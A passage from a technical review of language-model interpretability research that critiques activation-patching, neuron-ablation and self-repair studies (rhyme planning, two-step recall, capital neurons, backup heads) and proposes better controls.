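In that model, Ma and Rui also patched one layer at a time. The effect of the last word fell sharply around layer 30 of 62, just as the effect of the newline rose. The newline's effect peaked at 0.63 at layer 33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.78, which is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts. Patching the comma between the two had no effect, and patching zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence into the last word did not produce the new rhyme. A larger experiment that added average differences between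 rhyme groups found the same shift from the last word to the newline, with success rates of 0.85 to 0.95 at the newline.

They traced the handover to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. To isolate the route through these heads, they changed only the last word's state, recorded the heads' resulting outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of overwriting the whole state at the newline. Patching one head at a time had no effect, nor did patching MLP outputs at the newline.

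Overwriting the newline's hidden state did not change the rhyme in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Yet in the largest model of each family, a linear classifier could predict the coming rhyme much better from the newline's state than from the states after it.

Ma and Rui conclude that these models do not use the information at the newline, but their test doesn't quite establish that, because the last word was still in place and later tokens could attend to it directly. If the model uses both positions but relies more on the last word, patching the newline alone will fail to change the output, just as removing one of two redundant units does. Blocking attention to the last word and then patching the newline would settle the question.

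### Early commitment in small models

Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for possible rhymes at the newline, and that intervening there changes how the next line ends. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same behaviour in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He uses "prolepsis" to mean that early layers determine an answer, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it.

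In one test, the model had to finish a poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth begins "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed transcoder features for words ending in "-out" and activated one for "around", at each token position in turn. Intervening at one position raised the probability of "around" to 0.457, while intervening at any other left it near 0.00000005.

The first version of the paper called that position the planning site and treated the result as a replication of the finding in Claude. A correction in July 2026 states that the position is the final token of the prompt, and that the same intervention at the newline has no effect in these models. The model predicts the rhyme word at the final token, so activating an "around" feature there is much like activating a "say Austin" feature just before the answer. The result therefore shows that the feature can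 promote the word, but not that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance.

Jacopin also copied the whole state at this position from prompts with other rhymes. This lowered the logit of the model's original choice by 9.72 but never produced the target rhyme. Copying the state after the last layer must reproduce the source prompt's prediction, so either he copied from an earlier layer or the source prompts did not lead to the target word. The failure is therefore weak evidence for his view that methods that work on the residual stream cannot detect rhyme planning.

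The evidence that the commitment is irrevocable comes mainly from factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin overwrote the states of the subject, such as the name of a car maker, in blocks of four layers. Overwriting layers 0 to 3 changed 22.5% of predictions, layers 8 to 11 changed 17.6%, and layers 12 to 15 changed none. He concludes that the model's prediction is fixed by layer 12. But the results would be the same if later positions had simply received the information they needed from the subject by then. Testing whether the answer can still change requires overwriting the state of the last token, and a copy made there at a late enough layer always changes the answer.

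One of his own results also suggests the opposite. Gemma 2 2B rhymed 2 of 10 couplets when run normally and 8 of 10 when he skipped its last two layers. If that difference holds up in a larger sample, the last layers often override a rhyme that the earlier layers had predicted.

### Copying a state to an earlier time

The experiments on ambiguous words, sentiment and rhyme copy a state between matching positions in two prompts. The early-output test in the GRU instead copies part of a state from the step before the assigned token to an earlier step in the same run. This tests both which token comes out and when.

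Moving a state backwards in time is also a smaller intervention in a transformer than in a GRU. Later positions in a transformer can still attend to every other earlier position, so overwriting one leaves most of the model's memory unchanged.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, ran an experiment similar to the GRU experiment, using a different method. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a fixed length, with prompts such as 'Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word "telescope"'. They replaced the state at "-word" with the state from a prompt that asked for a shorter sentence, then measured the logit of "telescope" at the point where the shorter sentence would end. Replacing the state at layers from about 4 to 18 raised the logit sharply, but replacing it at later layers had almost no effect.

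This test is cleaner than the GRU test in one respect. The length comes before "telescope" in the prompt, and a transformer's state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the copied state cannot contain information about which word to output and can only change the timing. However, the published measure is a logit relative to its highest value over all layers, which does not show how often the model would have ended the sentence early.

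A second experiment did measure the predicted ending. The prompts contained two random strings of equal length, and the model had to continue a third. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the states at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third would end at about the shorter length.

They also found three attention heads in layer 18 that read the target length. The heads' combined output grows steadily through the sentence and is largest just before the end. This resembles the GRU's counting neurons, but the researchers only observed these outputs and did not move them to an earlier word.

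A transformer version of the early-output test would do that, and would need to meet several conditions:

- **The copied values must not already contain the answer.** A late-layer state at the position that predicts "telescope" would output "telescope" anywhere. The values should come from one position earlier, or from a layer well before the transition depth.
- **The source run should end in a different word.** As in the GRU, this would separate timing from the word itself.
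- **The control should match the input token.** A state also contains the token at its own position. Copying from the same token at a point far from the end would show whether nearness to the end matters.
- **Position needs separate treatment.** GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, so a copied state brings its old position along. Llama instead encodes position inside attention, although its states can still contain a count that the model has worked out.
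- **The copy should cover only selected units.** An equal number of random units should fail. Overwriting the whole state could show that timing information is present, but not which neurons use it.

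## How many of the selected neurons are needed

If changing a group of neurons changes a model's answer, perhaps only a few of them are responsible. In October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. In one example, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons found in an attribution graph changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at 0.91.

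The essay does not explain why the group has 18 neurons, what values replaced theirs, or what effect smaller groups have. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) points out these gaps and asks whether four of the neurons, or a different four, might have been enough. The same question applies to the 23 neurons that Arora and colleagues picked by hand for their capitals circuit.

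Qwen3-32B did not fit in the available memory, so Yavuz selected new groups of 12 neurons in four smaller models and tested every subset of each group. All the interventions were at the last token of the prompt. In this section, "late" refers to layer depth, not token position.

### Choosing 12 neurons

Yavuz measured the logit difference between the correct answer and one alternative, called the margin $m$. If $m_0$ is the margin in the intact model and $m(S)$ the margin after an intervention on the neurons in $S$, the effect is

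$$\Delta(S) = m_0 - m(S).$$

A ratio $\Delta(S)/m_0$ of 0.27 means that the margin fell by 27%. Above 1, the model prefers the alternative, and the answer has flipped.

The selection began with an estimate for every neuron in the layers under study. For zeroing, the estimate is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the margin. For patching, it is

$$(a_{\text{target}} - a_{\text{source}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

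where $a_{\text{target}}$ is the activation on the prompt under test and $a_{\text{source}}$ the value to copy in. Yavuz then intervened on single neurons to measure their real effects, and took the six with the largest measured effects plus the next six by estimate. The second half gives neurons that do little alone a chance to enter the group.

Even so, both criteria measure neurons one at a time. In the two-unit OR example from the first section, the gradient and the effect of removing one unit are both zero, so neither unit would be selected.

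Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, counting the empty one, few enough to test them all. As a control, Yavuz applied the same intervention to 12 random neurons, drawn once per question, with the same number in each layer as the selected neurons.

### A constant signal

The first study gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the difference between the logits of the two letters by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons left it unchanged.

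The group passed several other checks. The single-neuron effects added up almost perfectly, the subsets ranked nearly the same on reworded questions, and the group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Most researchers would have taken these results as good evidence for a group of capital neurons.

But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% at most, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Replacing the values with averages over other questions also had almost no effect.

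Swapping has little effect because the activations typically differ by only 0.12 from one question to another, while their typical size is 2.53. Zeroing therefore changes an activation about 20 times as much as swapping does. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, a swap should change the margin by roughly 1%, and less on average because the differences go in both directions.

If these neurons passed the answer "Paris" to the rest of the model, replacing their values with those from a question about Sweden should have lowered the model's confidence in Paris. It did not, so the model seems to depend on the neurons for something that all the questions have in common.

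Yavuz doesn't identify what the most influential neuron, number 692 in layer 14, contributes. It probably doesn't push toward one letter, because it had the largest effect on all ten questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the two options. A fixed push toward "A" would raise the margin in one order and lower it in the other. The neuron could instead strengthen whichever preference the model already has, perhaps by helping later layers process the prompt as a two-option question, or by changing the scale of the final normalisation as entropy neurons do. Repeating the ablation with that scale frozen would test the normalisation explanation.

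### From Scar to Simba

The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model answered nearly all of the single steps correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Yavuz analyzed only the questions where the model got both steps and the combined question right, with a margin of at least 1.

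For each chain, Yavuz ran the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the values of 12 neurons from its last token into the combined question.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, range over chains | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
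| Smallest subset that flips the answer, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped chains with separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

When the models wrote out their answers under patching, they began with the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 9, 9 and 8 chains.

Zeroing has a different effect from patching. In the typical chain, patching raised the logit of the intermediate answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7. Zeroing a separately selected group lowered the correct answer's logit more, by 5.4, and raised the intermediate answer's less, by 2.7. When asked where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, Qwen3-1.7B output "France" after zeroing, which is neither the correct answer nor the painter's name.

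When the small models get a two-step question wrong, they usually stop at the first step. For example, they answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. If Qwen3-32B tends to fail the same way, damage to the second step could be enough to produce "Simba" in the 18-neuron demonstration, even if the 18 neurons contain nothing about how the two characters are related.

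Some of the patching effect also comes from general disruption. When Yavuz patched in values from the combined question of a different chain, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%, depending on the model. This was about half the drop that the matching values caused, and not quite enough to flip the typical answer.

Another problem is that the matching values come from the point where the model is about to output "Simba". Some of the patched neurons may just promote that name, in which case copying them resembles copying a whole late-layer state. The flips show that a few neurons can produce the intermediate answer, but not that the model uses those neurons when it computes "Scar".

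### Separate subsets that each flip the answer

To flip the *Lion King* answer, Yavuz had to patch at least four neurons in the Qwen model, seven in the Gemma model and eight in the Llama model. The effect grew gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons. Across chains, the sum of the single-neuron effects predicted the effect of patching a subset well, though the subset's effect was about 20% smaller than the sum.

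Many chains also had two flipping subsets with no neuron in common. Additive effects could explain this more simply than two independent mechanisms for the same answer. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 and that the effects add up. If the original margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so three separate groups can each do it. If the original margin is 6.5 and each neuron's effect is unchanged, the flip takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap.

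If the effects are additive, two separate subsets can each flip the answer only if the whole group lowers the margin by more than twice its original value. The data fit this account fairly well. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B, and some chains are counted up to three times because several models solved them.

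This redundancy therefore differs from that in the OR example, where removing one unit has no effect because the other takes over. Here each neuron has an effect, and the group has more than enough influence to cause the flip.

Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their logits and did not check that each makes the model write the intermediate answer. The four subsets checked this way on the *Lion King* chain, all in Qwen3-1.7B, have four neurons each and share two of them, so they are not separate. Chains without separate subsets among the 12 candidates may still have them among the thousands of other neurons.

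### Other questions and larger models

Each group worked almost equally well on other phrasings of its own question, where the ranking of the 4,095 non-empty subsets correlated at 0.97 or 0.98 with the original ranking. Each group had very little effect on other chains. When Yavuz patched the same neurons with values from the other chain's own first-step question, the margin fell by a median of 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the original chain.

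The capital neurons transferred to every question because they did something every question needed, so wide transfer does not necessarily count in a group's favour. We would expect neurons that carry specific content to transfer weakly to other chains.

The study is small, with at most 11 chains per model and a single random group per question. The two-step experiments also used low-precision arithmetic with errors of up to 0.5 logits, which could hide small interactions between neurons.

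It is also unclear whether groups this small would be enough in a model the size of Qwen3-32B. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. That test covers everything a model does on ordinary text, so it gives only a rough idea of how many neurons one answer needs.

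Studies of single facts in 8-billion-parameter models also suggest that larger groups of neurons are needed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs to retrieve an attribute of a person or thing. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, these sets often skipped layers.

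### Five late neurons in Gemma 2 2B

A blog post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, reports a similar result with even fewer neurons. Its author used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers of 9,216 neurons. After "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model preferred "Austin" to "Sacramento" by about 6.1 logits. The author ran the same prompt with San Francisco in place of Dallas and scored each neuron by

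$$(a_{\text{SF}} - a_{\text{Dallas}})\,\frac{\partial\,(z_{\text{Sacramento}} - z_{\text{Austin}})}{\partial a},$$

which is the same kind of estimate that Yavuz used. Patching the highest-scoring neurons at the last token changed the preference to "Sacramento" in 9 of 12 runs. When the author chose neurons only from layers 18 to 25, as few as five were enough. Neurons from layers 0 to 8 had almost no effect, and those from layers 9 to 17 had a partial one.

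Shifting the neurons' activations in the opposite direction reversed the effect in all 12 runs, while changing random neurons had almost no effect. But using activations from the wrong source prompt weakened the effect only moderately, so part of the effect was probably not specific to California.

According to the post's summary, neuron 270 in layer 19 alone raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7, but the detailed account describes a patch of several neurons at several token positions. Neuron 270 accounted for 70% to 80% of that patch's predicted effect, and the prediction was about 35% too high.

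A commenter objected that none of this is surprising, because even if the neurons were random, a search that sorts them by gradient would find a small set with a large effect. The author replied that the ranking uses the activation difference as well as the gradient. Many neurons with a large gradient hardly change between the two prompts, many that change a lot have almost no gradient, and neither kind transfers the answer. The author found it more surprising that the selected neurons were also easier to interpret. On average, their highest activations stood out from the rest of the prompt about twice as much as those of other neurons.

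The reply explains why the ranking works but doesn't really answer the objection. The activation difference times the gradient estimates the patching effect itself, so sorting by it should find effective neurons in almost any network. Comparing them with random neurons doesn't help much either. If the patching effects of all 239,616 neurons were independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, no neuron would have a special role, but the top 100 would still have a combined effect about 36 times the typical size for 100 random ones. The selected neurons' sharper peaks may also result partly from the selection, because neurons with a larger activation difference tend to have more pronounced peaks (the reported correlation is 0.39).

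The depth of the effective neurons is more informative, since the ranking didn't guarantee that late layers would do better than early ones. Still, the late layers' advantage at the last token is roughly what one would expect, because information about Dallas has to reach that position before neurons there can use it. The author describes the work as exploratory, with one base model and few kinds of prompt.

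Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of the objection in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods showed apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. They note that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They think researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives, not only against the absence of any effect.

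### How self-repair hides necessary units

An important unit can also look unimportant because of *self-repair*, the compensation by later components mentioned in the first section. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this compensation in factual recall, where removing one attention layer made another attention layer contribute more.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a well-known case in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads help produce "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". In the intact model, the correct name's logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

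A search that removes components only from the intact model would therefore underrate the three main heads and largely miss the eight backups. The remedy of Gong and colleagues is to remove the main set $\mathcal{S}$ first and then test every other component $u$ again:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } \mathcal{S} \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}.$$

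In the OR example, removing $a$ alone has an effect of 0 and removing it after $b$ has an effect of 1, so its growth is 1. In GPT-2 Small, growth ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads rather than to damage in general. The method works only if the main set is already known, and they tested it on attention heads, not neurons.

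Some self-repair needs no backup unit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed attention heads and froze everything after them except the scale of the final normalisation. The change in scale alone recovered a significant part of the lost logit difference. Removing a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left.

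### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most "backup" units already oppose the main unit in the intact model and have less to oppose when it goes silent. The paper calls these units *counterweights*, whereas "backup" suggests a unit that switches on when another fails.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention. Their four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner. If a neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to $v$ is a dose of

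$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint, not the margin. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed the dose of the core neurons and measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, the result was close to a straight line:

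$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. One neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 5.7 in the intact model, but its contribution rose to +8.7 over the range of doses tested. This neuron would appear to work against the right answer if studied only in the intact model, but to support it if the core were disabled first.

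A unit that switched on only below some threshold would produce a bend instead of a line. The straight line is evidence against sudden activation, although it is based on only five doses within the natural range. The two accounts also overlap. For example, with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, a unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 when the core is at its midpoint. This unit would look like a dormant backup in single ablations, even though it follows the line exactly.

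Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling by normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than the 2024 work would suggest. The earlier experiments removed attention heads, which may account for some of the difference.

The dose formula also shows how extreme zeroing can be. Suppose one of Yavuz's capital neurons has a value of 2.50 on one question and 2.62 on another. Setting it to zero is a dose of about 43, whereas natural values lie between −1 and 1.

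### Controls for a selected group

Yavuz recommends that researchers report three things besides a random control: the effect of values from comparable prompts, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and the original margin. The first would have immediately revealed the problem with the capital neurons. The margin matters because the same neurons can look indispensable when it is large and replaceable when it is small.

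To address the objection to gradient ranking, a control should go through the same selection. Researchers could use the ranking to find neurons that change "Scar" to an unrelated name when given their values from a prompt that the model answers with that name. If five neurons can do that as easily as they produce "Simba", the small number reflects the ranking more than how the model answers the riddle. Running the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights would serve a similar purpose. Researchers should also draw many random sets, because a single one cannot show how unusual the selected group is. The entropy-neuron study by Tighidet and colleagues compared its group with 100 random sets.

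Researchers can check for self-repair by removing the selected group and then testing the remaining units again, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads. Repeating the removal with the normalisation scale frozen would distinguish rescaling from compensation by other units.

Testing every subset is practical only for small groups, because each extra neuron doubles the number of runs. The 18 neurons in the *Lion King* demonstration have 262,144 subsets. For groups of that size, a researcher could remove neurons one at a time, stopping when removing another would keep the answer from flipping. The neurons left would be one small sufficient subset. Searching the other neurons the same way would then show whether they contain another.
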